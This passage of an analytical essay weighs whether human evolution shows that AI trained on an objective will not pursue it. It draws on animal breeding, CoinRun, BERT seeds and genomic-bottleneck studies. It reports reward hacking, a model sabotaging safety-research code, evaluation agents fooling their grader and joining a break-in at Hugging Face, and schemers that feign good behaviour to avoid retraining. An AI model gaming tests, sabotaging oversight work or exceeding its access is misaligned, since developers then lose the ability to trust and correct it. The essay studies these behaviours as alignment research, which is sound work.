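The first commenter replies that targets in reinforcement learning change too. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, improved by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that beat weak early versions would have earned rewards until later versions learned to defend against it. Sotala answers that winning was the objective throughout, whereas selection on the bacteria reversed. But leaving descendants was always the objective for the bacteria too. Whether the target moved depends on whether one describes it as a tactic or a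 result, and the two cases look much the same under either description.

Sotala's later comments separate two arguments. Sotala accepts the weaker one, that a drive keeps operating when its original purpose no longer applies, so an AI trained to do X in one setting may not do X in another. The stronger one is that human behaviour has become unrecognisable by the standard of what selection favoured, so an AI's will too. Sotala rejects this because people still make art, seek status and raise children. The commenter thinks the weaker argument is enough to cause trouble, since an old drive can produce entirely new behaviour. For nearly all of history, for example, nobody tried to eradicate a disease, but after people with the usual curiosity, altruism and fear of death learned about microbes, they soon eradicated smallpox.

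Whether humans pursue evolution's objective depends on how that objective is described, which is a problem for a determination rule. Humans don't pursue fitness as such, but most of them do pursue the welfare of their children as such. The test of separating the trait from survival favours describing the objective as fitness, so steps 1 and 2 of the argument stand. But Sotala's essay shows how much the result depends on identifying the objective correctly. Developers can misidentify theirs in the other direction if they describe it as care for people when they reward only signs of it.

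### Turner on reward

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) similarly argues that reward in reinforcement learning is only the signal that changes the agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He was responding to the many people who expected advanced agents to be reward optimisers because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward.

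Suppose you go out for pizza with friends and enjoy it. Your brain strengthens the thoughts that led you there, perhaps that the shop is nearby and that it would be fun to see your friends, so you become more likely to think and act that way again. If you had gone because you thought pizza would activate your reward circuitry, your brain would have strengthened that thought, and you might in time come to care about reward itself. But your brain can only strengthen thoughts you had. A robot that receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin is probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations. Nobody expects the robot to end up wanting blue walls because the room has them, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to want reward.

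Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this gives no advantage to an agent that wants the reward itself, because training selects just as strongly for agents that pursue anything that always accompanies reward. In the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, the colour red always accompanies reward.

Turner also uses human evolution here, but only as a counterexample to the rule that selecting for X always produces a system that optimises for X. A single case is enough to refute that rule, but the argument from human evolution requires more support because its conclusion is that selecting for X *doesn't* produce such a system.

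Turner later limited the claim to methods such as PPO, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly rather than having it plan towards predicted reward. Some critics still reject it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern, who holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms produce agents that optimise for reward. Part of the disagreement may come from two meanings of "goal". *Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the measure used to judge an agent's behaviour during learning from the state the agent tries to bring about when it acts. Once training stops, only the second has any influence. The two are harder to separate in people, who never stop learning.

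Language models have also weakened one of Turner's arguments, as Turner has since acknowledged. People come to value their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system, and Turner had assumed that an AI would likewise learn about reward too late for it to become a main goal. But language models learn about reward, and about AI systems that crave it, from text before reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen computations about reward that the model already has.

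Reward hacking doesn't show that a model wants the reward signal for its own sake. A model that writes the expected answers into its program, instead of solving the problem, has found an unintended way to pass. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, Claude did so in less than 0.2% of about 33,000 trials.

A more recent incident is harder to classify. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI turned a shared software registry into a message board, and about 700 of them later took part in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that an independent investigation found much of the activity aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded the agents. This looks more like pursuit of the score than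 a hard-coded answer does. But some agents showed restraint, and an agent may want a good grade for the sake of something else. Brennan and colleagues also point out that the observations don't establish how the agents acquired this behaviour.

### Dogs and domestication

Selective breeding avoids the dispute about what evolution was selecting for, because the breeder sets the criterion and can state it. Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares also consider it a closer match to AI training than natural selection is, since developers choose both the training environment and what to reward in it. Dogs are an encouraging case, judged by their breeders' aims. They have smaller adrenal glands and less stress hormone than wolves, and they respond strongly to human faces. Most breeds that attack people unprompted were bred for aggression.

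In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) summarises a paper he wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich that relies on the same contrast. They were answering Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that AI systems already meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection because they vary, later versions inherit from earlier ones, and the successful ones survive in the market. Hendrycks infers that competition will make AI systems selfish and deceptive. Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions hold but deny that they lead to selfishness. Dogs also meet the conditions, but they became mostly friendly because people decided which ones could breed. In their view, only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, and AI systems are still domesticated because people decide which models to build and release.

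Boudry argues that competition between companies doesn't change this if customers want safe products. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. But Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that if anyone let highly intelligent AI systems fight over resources and copy themselves without human control, the survivors could well want to dominate.

Boudry and Friederich are right that Lewontin's conditions leave the objective open. Wolves and sheepdogs both meet those conditions, so the conditions can't determine what an animal wants. But the contrast between blind and guided selection has a weakness. Darwin, in a passage Boudry quotes, wrote that people can act "only on external and visible characters". A breeder who wants a loyal dog can only choose dogs that behave loyally when someone is watching, so the criterion is observed behaviour. This has worked well enough with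 dogs, which people watch all day and which can't tell when they are being assessed.

Boudry also admits that domestication hasn't removed older motivations. Dogs still bite now and then, and cattle, sheep and pigs still struggle for their lives after thousands of years of breeding for docility. Boudry suggests that developers should aim for AI systems that never resist being switched off, with a level of submission similar to that of the cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten. No farmer has bred an animal that submissive. Even an animal with the right motives may satisfy them in the wrong way. One defender of the breeding analogy imagines dogs bred into superintelligence, which might replace humanity with owners who love and play with them more than people ever could.

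### Foxes, hens and beetles

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment for decades, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). It started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. An experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke and handle it, and repeated the test as the pup grew. The team usually let no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. They gave the foxes no training, so that any change in tameness would be genetic.

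The team classed 18% of pups as elite by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. These foxes whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked the experimenters. They seem to want roughly what the breeders selected for, friendly contact with people. But the test could also reward a lack of fear, since a fox that likes people and one that merely isn't afraid of them could both take food from a hand. After 12 generations of selection, the foxes' resting level of stress hormones was little more than half that of unselected foxes, and pups became fearful at about nine weeks instead of six. The elite foxes evidently both liked people and feared them less, but we can't tell from the score how much of each was present.

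A small change in the selection criterion can reverse the motivation it produces. In a crowded cage, the hen that lays the most eggs may be the one that bullies the others, so a breeder who picks the best individual layers can end up with violent hens. William Muir also bred for egg production, but in a study published in 1996 he selected whole cages of related hens by their combined results. Within a few generations, yearly mortality in the group cages fell from 68% to about 9%, and egg production rose. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, lists Muir's experiment as the first commercial use of group selection in animals.

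Michael Wade tried group selection on flour beetles in the 1970s. He chose groups by how many adults they contained and used them to start new groups, without mixing beetles from different groups. After nine rounds, the populations selected for larger groups averaged 178 beetles and those selected for smaller groups averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

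The objective clearly had a large effect, but no beetle was trying to keep its group small. A group can shrink because its members lay fewer eggs or because they eat more of each other's eggs, and either would have met Wade's objective. Goodnight notes that Wade did not examine the genetic basis of the difference, and thinks it probably lay partly in how the beetles affected one another.

Goodnight's own experiments tested how much such results depend on which other species is present. Goodnight kept two species of flour beetle together and selected these mixed communities for the population size of either species or for how readily its members left. Selection changed all four traits. When Goodnight separated the species and measured each one alone, the differences between the selected lines disappeared. When each species got a new partner from an unselected stock, the differences in leaving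 returned but those in population size did not. The differences in leaving therefore depended on having the other species present, while those in population size depended on the partner stock the beetles had evolved with. Changing the partner was a small-scale distribution shift, and it affected the two kinds of trait differently even though the same procedure had selected both.

### Four lines of running mice

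A test of constancy most needs several separate populations bred for exactly the same thing. None of these experiments has them, but an experiment on mice bred for running does. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* describes how researchers bought 112 males and 112 females in 1993, let them breed at random for two generations, and then set up eight lines that never interbred. They picked four at random to be High Runner lines and kept the other four as controls.

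The criterion is precisely defined as a mouse's total wheel revolutions on days five and six of a six-day test. Each mouse gets a running wheel, 1.12 metres in circumference, when it is about six to eight weeks old. *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice* explains that the first four days don't count because mice may at first be wary of a new object. In each selected line, the male and female that run the most in each of about ten families become breeders. Brothers and sisters don't mate, which limits inbreeding. The mice in *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution* came from 68 generations of this selection.

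Theodore Garland and colleagues compared the lines at generation 43 in *How to Run Far* (2011). The selected mice ran 2.85 times as many revolutions a day as the controls. The four selected lines did not differ detectably in total revolutions, but they did differ in average speed and in how long they ran. In two of them, a mutation that roughly halves the muscle in the hind legs also became common. Selecting for revolutions therefore produced similar totals across the four lines but did not determine how the mice reached them.

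It is less clear whether all four lines came to run further for the same reason. A mouse may run further because it enjoys running more, because it is restless, or because it tires less easily. *Cerebellum Transcriptome of Mice Bred for High Voluntary Activity* looked for differences in gene activity that might relate to reward-dependent behaviour, in a part of the brain involved in movement. It compared eight males from one selected line with eight from one control line, so it can't show whether the other three selected lines changed in the same way. That would require the same measurements in all eight lines.

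The mice support a determination rule, but not the one the argument from human evolution needs. The objective reliably fixed performance under the test conditions, but it left speed, running time and anatomy free to vary, and perhaps motivation too. Like turtles, the mice provide no evidence about whether selection makes animals pursue the objective itself, because no mouse could aim to maximise its revolutions on days five and six.

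### Networks trained for the same objective

AI researchers can hold an objective fixed more strictly than breeders can. Lauro Langosco and colleagues did so in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the far right of the level often ran past it to the right-hand end when it was moved, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles. Agents trained with the coin elsewhere in even a small percentage of levels made this mistake much less often. Both groups had the same reward, so the objective can't explain the difference.

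In another of their games, the agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents tended to gather keys they had no use for. Arguably, they had come to value keys for their own sake, as people do with money, though "value" may be too strong a word for such small networks.

The levels need not differ. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began with the same pretrained parameters and saw the same examples. Only a random seed differed, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of a small final layer. On ordinary test questions, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from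 0% to 66% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence uses the same words as the first but doesn't follow from it.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern the same year in networks trained to detect eye disease in retinal photographs. Networks that differed only in their random seeds performed about equally well on familiar kinds of image, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training set. These differences are in judgement rather than motivation, but they show that the same objective, data and algorithm can produce systems that perform similarly in training conditions and differ more outside them.

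More recent experiments change the instructions a model receives during training but keep the training target the same. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a language model on answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. Ordinarily a model would learn both habits. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later wrote in English, but still in capitals. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so producing it required less change to the model's general habits.

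Anthropic applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. One trick was to make the program exit early with a signal that the tests would count as success. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time its behaviour worsened in other ways. It cooperated with malicious users in test scenarios and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage it 12% of the time.

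The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that said cheating was acceptable, for instance because it would help them understand the tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The added line changed only what the behaviour meant in context, since the tests, the rewards and the rewarded behaviour were the same. The model's pretraining text associates cheating against instructions with bad characters, but a model that cheats with permission is following instructions.

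This is better evidence for assessing the evolution argument than CoinRun or the study of BERT, because it concerns a large language model and behaviour that reflects something like character. It also shows that the objective, narrowly understood as the rule for giving rewards, can't be the whole determinant. Widening the determinant to include the prompts and the rest of the training environment might bring it closer to fixing the outcome, but humans and AI would then no longer match, because our ancestors' successes didn't come with text explaining how to interpret them.

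### Selection in a shared environment

Brennan and colleagues give a mathematical reason to look at the environment as well as the objective. In their model, copies of an agent repeatedly choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of these choices, the same one for every copy. Only the copies that made that choice reproduce. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task 80% of the time and following the rule 20% of the time.

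An individual copy has the best chance of success if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does this, the whole population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. Let f be the fraction of copies that choose the task, and let each successful copy leave k copies. The population's average growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

log k + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 0.8, so the best population divides its choices in the same proportion as the rewards. With k = 2, it grows by about 21% per generation over the long run. If 95% of the copies choose the task, the population grows by about 5%, and if half do, it doesn't grow at all. A copy in the best population succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% for one that always chooses the task. The reasoning is similar to that of the gamblers who stake 20% of their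 wealth.

Selection for reproduction therefore favours agents that don't maximise their own chance of reproducing. An agent's choices also depend on how often its environment rewards each one. If people in that environment reward good conduct, the agent comes to choose as they do, which Brennan and colleagues call socialisation. Later training that rewards only the task reverses this. The more human rewards the agent has experienced and remembers, the longer the reversal takes, although the agent may occasionally depart from good conduct well before its general tendency changes.

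The exact proportions depend on assuming that all copies face the same conditions and that failures leave no copies. Brennan and colleagues tested the ideas on small neural networks and don't claim that deployed language models work this way. The model is still a useful counterexample, because even in a very simple world where everyone knows the objective, being selected for X doesn't mean maximising X.

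### Several motivations can earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a general account of these results. They treat an AI's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that affect its actions. Training gives a pattern more influence if the actions it leads to earn reward. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the AI expects to lead to some outcome. To predict which motivations will survive, one draws a causal diagram from the AI's actions through test results and the grader's score to reward, and from reward to influence over the AI's behaviour after release. One then uses the diagram to estimate how much pursuing a given outcome would increase the influence of the motivation behind it.

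Wanting reward does this. So does wanting something that comes after reward in the diagram. An AI that wants a world full of paperclips may need to be released to make them, so it gets high reward during training as a means to that end. Mallen and Shlegeris call such an AI a schemer. The right mixture of desires for things that come before reward can also work, such as wanting both to pass tests and to please the grader. They call such a mixture a kludge.

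Suppose a programming task has 100 tests. Five of them are wrong, so a program can pass those five only by departing from what the developers wanted. The following table uses these invented numbers and assumes that each AI is highly competent.

| What the AI wants | Tests passed | Does it pursue reward as such? | Response if developers credibly offer high reward for harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
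| Reward | 100 | Yes | Accepts |
| Influence after release | 100 | No | Declines, so that developers won't retrain it |
| Paperclips in the distant future | 100 | No | Probably declines, for the same reason |
| A well-tuned mixture of passing tests and pleasing the grader | 100 | No | Depends on the mixture |
| What the developers intended | 95 | No | Declines |

Training can't distinguish between the first four motivations, because they produce identical behavior on the task. Some of them are aimed at the outer objective itself and some aren't, so the objective doesn't even determine whether a trained AI will pursue it, which is the yes-or-no question the evolution argument is meant to answer. The intended motivation scores slightly lower because the tests are flawed. Inoculation prompting can remove this disadvantage, since an AI that follows instructions also scores 100 if it is told to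 pass every test, including the wrong ones.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training always to produce the highest-scoring motivation. Many current models probably finish training without trying some tricks that would have raised their reward, so training never strengthens those tricks. Developers also test a model before release and change the training if they dislike what they see, which works against an AI that openly seeks reward. Inductive bias decides between motivations that score equally well.

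These differences in motivation matter because they can lead to very different behaviour later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the follow-up post, gives the example of an AI that cheats on tests. If it cheats because it wants reward in general, a more capable version might seek reward in new and dangerous ways, such as taking control from people. If cheating is one of many narrow habits, the AI is much less likely to come up with an unprecedented plan. The post compares this to how people differ in curiosity, appetite for risk and desire for children. Selection favoured all of these traits in some of our ancestors, and they now lead to very different lives.

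In these terms humans are a kludge, and the model allows AI to become one too. But the model also gives a reason to doubt that it will. A collection of narrow drives does badly on an unfamiliar task, whereas an AI that already knows which actions earn reward can do well by wanting reward or something that depends on it. The more varied the training, the more often this advantage helps. Our ancestors lacked it because they had no concept of fitness.

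The follow-up post also names two influences that the model omits. An AI may change its motivations by reflecting on them, and AI systems that communicate and remember may develop something like a culture. Much of what people want today comes from culture rather than from selection on their ancestors' behaviour. If the same becomes true of AI, even a complete account of the rewards in training would leave out part of what determines its goals.

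## What the optimiser changes: a genome or a network's weights

Trut's foxes became tame because breeding changed the genes that each litter inherited, and each pup's brain then developed on its own. Gradient descent instead adjusts a network's weights, the parameters that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. A weight is more like a connection between two brain cells than like a gene.

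Quintin Pope's *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) bases an objection to the argument from human evolution on this difference. If evolution acted on the genome that a mind develops from, while training acts on the mind itself, then humans and AI systems differ in a way that could well affect what they want, even if both come from a process that optimises for a score.

### Two levels and one

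Evolution is a form of bi-level optimisation, in which an outer process shapes a learner that then learns through an inner process. Natural selection, the outer process, changes which genes are common. The genes guide the growth of a brain, including its reward circuitry, which responds to events such as a sweet taste by strengthening whatever the brain did just before. The brain learns throughout life by changing the connections between its cells. Death erases those changes, except what the person taught others. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope assumes two brain updates per second and a generation of 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion inner steps for every outer one.

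A small model shows how the extra level restricts selection. Let g be a genetic setting for how rewarding people find contact with a baby. Let c be the strength of an adult's desire to care for children, and f the strength of a desire to maximise fitness as such. Suppose that fitness is F = 2c + 5f. In ancestral conditions, raising g by 1 raises c by 1 but leaves f at zero, because nobody has the concept of fitness. The effect of the gene on fitness is therefore

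dF/dg = 2 · dc/dg + 5 · df/dg = 2 · 1 + 5 · 0 = 2

Selection raises g, and with it c, the desire to care for children. It never raises f, however useful f would be. An optimiser that could change c and f directly would raise f two and a half times as fast as c, because the slope is 5 for f and 2 for c.

Most AI training has no comparable outer loop, although developers try different architectures and settings. Researchers have experimented with two-level methods, such as Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning. According to Pope, that method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

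Yudkowsky agrees that the two processes differ here but thinks the difference makes AI more dangerous. He argues that natural selection found simpler solutions because it had to work through a narrow channel of information, whereas gradient descent can find stranger ones. Pope replies in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that gradient descent already tends strongly towards simple solutions, and that the level at which each process acts matters more than the width of the channel.

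### The genomic bottleneck

The genome is far too small to list every connection in a human brain, as Zador (2019) calculates in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. There are about 10¹⁴ connections, so the full list needs 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or about 1/600,000 of what the list needs.

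Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Because of it, the genome must contain rules for wiring, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", since it can't contain a wiring diagram. Very small animals don't have this problem, as the following table shows. The figures for language models assume 16 bits per parameter.

| | Number of parts | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Genome of the worm *C. elegans* | 100 million letters | 2 × 10⁸ |
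| Wiring of the worm's nervous system | 302 neurons | About 9 × 10⁴ |
| Human genome | 3 billion letters | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Wiring of the human brain | 100 trillion connections | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Language model with 8 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Kimi K2, a large open model released in 2025 | About 1 trillion parameters | 1.6 × 10¹³ |

Pope argues that the number of parameters strongly affects how a system learns, so AI networks should be compared with brains rather than genomes. His argument is more convincing for large models than for small ones. Kimi K2 has about 300 times as many parameters as the genome has letters, and the brain has about 100 times as many connections as Kimi K2 has parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters is much closer in size to the genome than to the brain.

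A small genome can still determine a great deal of behaviour. Zador gives the example of deer mice. Some species dig much longer and more elaborate burrows than others, and pups raised by a mother of another species grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers stopped every neuron in mouse embryos from releasing chemical signals. The brain's anatomy was unchanged, down to its fine structure.

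Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how far a network's abilities can be compressed. They used a small network as the genome. It takes the labels of any two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The larger network recognised handwritten digits and had 636,010 parameters. A genome network with 1,973 parameters could generate a version of it that scored 94% before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. A genome network with 613 parameters generated a version that scored 79%.

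In another of their experiments, a simulated cheetah earned reward for running fast. Ordinary training often produced a cheetah that tumbled on its head or slid on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. Cheetahs controlled by networks generated from a compressed genome ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. The bottleneck therefore changed the solution training produced, although the reward was the same.

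But these experiments leave out the part of evolution that matters most to Pope's argument. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both networks, and they fitted the genome network to weights that the larger network had learned. They acknowledge that in biology, nothing a parent's brain learns gets written back into the genome in this way. They showed that a small genome can encode a lot of behaviour, but not that natural selection could find such a genome.

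The same limitation applies to Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. Their networks read a string of ones and zeros and had to output whether the last N digits contained an odd or even number of ones, for every N up to 40. When they trained the connections between modules directly, the number of parameters grew in proportion to the maximum N. When a small genome network generated those connections, the number hardly grew. The generated networks also withstood random damage better, at least when the modules were small. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compressed genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. Learning during use helped the grown networks adapt, but their initial wiring mattered more. The paper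 cautions that the random networks also had a different distribution of weights, which may account for part of the advantage.

The bottleneck doesn't by itself explain why humans lack a desire for fitness. The genome's 6 billion bits could hold several hundred long books, and a definition of inclusive genetic fitness takes only a few lines. It is harder to connect that definition to a brain that hasn't learned anything yet.

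### Can genes specify what a person values?

Turner's 2022 essay on the genome explains this problem by comparing it to one that AI developers face. Suppose a developer wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of trees, but nobody can know before training which pattern of activity in the network will represent it. The developer therefore can't write a program in advance that detects when the AI believes there are more trees and rewards it for that belief.

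The genome has a similar limitation with the concept of death. A child forms this concept somewhere in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, but exactly where and how depends on what the child learns. Turner concludes that genes can't directly specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes a person afraid. The same applies to thoughts about one's family, one's status or cheating on a partner. But genes can specify circuits that respond to the senses, because the nerves from the eyes and tongue arrive in predictable places. For example, a circuit connected to the eye could respond to cute faces with a burst of reward.

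The genome could get around the problem if a concept formed in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. Turner replies that people born blind care about others even though their brains are organised very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location for the concept of a person would miss it. The genome might also encode a few compressed examples, of trees say, and the brain could later find whichever neurons respond most to them. Nobody has shown that brains do this, but Turner's argument doesn't rule it out.

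Turner's essay first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. Turner then put the chance that genes have access to several such concepts at 8%, lowered it to 3%, and raised it to 30% in October 2024. The last change followed the invention of gradient routing, a training technique that confines what a network learns from certain data to a chosen part of the network. If developers can influence where a concept forms, perhaps genes can too.

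Genes can also affect values without specifying them. *The heritability of human values* uses evidence from behaviour genetics to criticise shard theory, Pope and Turner's account of how values form. But genetic differences might produce different values just by making some experiences more rewarding to one person than to another. A commenter on the post guesses that describing the brain's inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. A short list of inborn rewards can still have very reliable effects. Nearly all parents come to love their children, even if no gene encodes the concept of a child.

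Turner's comparison also weakens Pope's contrast, because it puts developers and the genome in the same position. Pope writes that gradient descent optimises values directly. It does change the weights that contain them, but the update depends only on how the weights affect the score, and developers usually can't tell which weights hold a motivation. In the maze example, gradient descent could directly change the weights behind the attractions to doors and to red things, but it strengthened both attractions equally.

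### Having a concept and acting on it

Like Yudkowsky in 2007, Pope argues that humans don't desire fitness because their ancestors had no concept of it. If no ancestral human had the concept, none could have been more inclined than others to value fitness, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary (the metric M in Frank's law is zero). Later humans would have come to value fitness only by coincidence. Pope compares this to steering a plane to a particular airport by changing the shape of its body before take-off, without knowing where the airport is.

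Hubinger and colleagues made a related point in 2019, in a passage that Pope quotes. Early humans could see food and feel pain, so a genome could specify desires about food and pain with little information. They could not have learned about DNA from anything they saw or felt. To want to spread their genes, they would have needed an inborn model of genetics, which would have taken far more information to specify.

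A language model's training text covers human values and the aims of AI developers, so later training can strengthen motivations that refer to those values and aims, just as it can strengthen motivations that refer to reward.

This advantage comes mainly from the network having the concept, not from gradient descent acting on weights. Suppose a network's output depends on f × s, where s is a signal the network produces when a concept applies and f is its weight. If the network lacks the concept, s is always zero, so changing f has no effect on the output. The slope for f is then also zero, so gradient descent can't adjust f and has no advantage over natural selection.

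Ancestral people did have concepts close to fitness, such as the number of their descendants or the strength of their family. Many people still value these things, which supports Pope's view that motivations attach to concepts people already have. But an available concept can still be unclear. A commenter on Pope's 2022 essay notes that many people care about doing what is right, although even professional philosophers disagree about what that means. A language model's training data will include many competing accounts, and the commenter asks how developers could ensure that the model comes to value the right one.

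Understanding an aim doesn't ensure pursuing it, either. People can know about inclusive fitness without trying to maximise it. The same is true of the brain's own reward. Byrnes knows that cocaine would strongly activate his brain's reward system, but he doesn't want to take any. A language model can likewise describe what its developers want, what would earn the most reward and what a villain in a novel would do next, but that doesn't determine which of these, if any, guides its actions.

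The human example is limited here because people came to understand fitness so late. Selection had already shaped their drives over many thousands of generations, and it has had only a few generations since then to act on how they respond to the concept. A language model understands its developers' aims while much of its training is still to come, and each update can strengthen or weaken its response to them. To learn from humans what happens in that situation, we would need a population that had known about fitness for thousands of generations, and none exists.

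Pope nevertheless agrees with the conclusion of the evolution argument. In "My objections", Pope writes that training a network on an objective "almost never" gives it the goal of maximising that objective. Language models predict text, but Pope sees no sign that they want to. A model told in a prompt that it can influence its future training text doesn't simply choose the text that would be easiest to predict. Human brains are also highly optimised to predict what people will see, yet nobody wants to sit in a dark room where every prediction would be correct. (Pope later conceded that this is slightly overstated, since people may learn to dislike unpredictable surroundings.) Pope therefore accepts step 4 on evidence unrelated to natural selection, but disagrees with Yudkowsky about which goals a trained AI will have and how it will behave in new situations.

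### One training run or two?

The usual version of the argument treats life in the ancestral environment as training and modern life as deployment, when people use the trained system. Pope objects that nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment, since each person's brain starts learning afresh from modern experience. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern humans are two training runs of the same learning process on different data, not one trained system moved from one environment to another.

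An adult forager who moves to a city is like a trained system in a new environment, while the upbringing of a forager's baby adopted by city parents is like a new training run. We would expect the child to grow up to differ from the forager's old neighbours far more than the adult does, in language, tastes and ambitions. Comparing ancestral with modern humans is like comparing the forager with the adopted child. Pope argues that this comparison exaggerates how much a single AI is likely to change after training.

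Pope applies the same reasoning to ice cream. Modern people ate it, their reward circuitry responded, and they became more likely to seek it out. They did not first learn to like berries and then pursue ice cream by mistake. This is ordinary learning from reward, and Pope thinks the only lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. Pope admits this isn't easy, because the reward often comes from another trained network that nobody fully understands.

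In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that if each person is a fresh training run, then what a system ends up wanting depends entirely on the details of its training. He does not find this reassuring, because developers will keep training new and more capable systems with new data and methods, and the details will change each time. Pope replied that a system's motivations could hardly come from anywhere else. In his view, the important question is whether the causes are arranged in the same way in humans and in AI. If systems trained by reward simply do what their training rewarded, that would be fairly good news for AI, but ancestral and modern people would still differ greatly, because each generation learns from different experience.

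Pope is right that the human case reveals little about how one trained system behaves in new surroundings, but the CoinRun agents provide a direct example. Each went through a single training run, and many then ran past the coin when the researchers moved it. Mowshowitz's point is about a different risk. If small changes in training can produce large changes in motivation, tests on one model are weaker evidence about its replacement.

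The claim about two runs also doesn't apply to everything in a person, since the circuits that make newborn babies respond to sweetness had no second training run. The usual description is roughly correct for such inborn drives, because one process shaped them in one environment and they now work in another. Their closest counterpart in AI is the reward function, which developers design for certain situations but which may also operate in others. Byrnes's story of the designer Ev is about this kind of mismatch. Pope rejects versions of the analogy that put programmers in evolution's place, because programmers' reasons for choosing a training method have little in common with what led evolution to produce a brain. That is a good reason not to predict programmers' choices from evolution, but it doesn't show that a reward designed for one environment will work well in another.

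### Three ways to match humans with AI

If evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training, a person's lifetime of learning may be a better one. Byrnes compares the genome to the code a programmer writes to train and run an AI, lifetime learning to training, and an adult to the trained system. Evolution then corresponds, at most, to an automated search for a few good settings. Pope adds that the brain's connections correspond to the network's weights, and its momentary activity to the network's activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input.

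Pope argues that once we know a person's learning process, reward circuitry and environment, we learn nothing more about their values from how evolution produced these. Lifetime learning also provides billions of cases rather than one species, and researchers can observe it and experiment on it today. In 2022, when thinking about how goals relate to an outer objective, Pope gave about 60% of the weight to lifetime learning, about 4% to evolution, and the other 36% to sources such as economics and current AI research. Pope later shifted much of the weight towards AI research.

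On this view, people come to value the things involved in their rewarding experiences. Someone who grew up loving a dog will probably not want a future without dogs, and Pope expects this would hold even if the person became enormously powerful. Most people would also refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a member of their family. Reward is the outer objective of their learning, but they don't pursue it as such.

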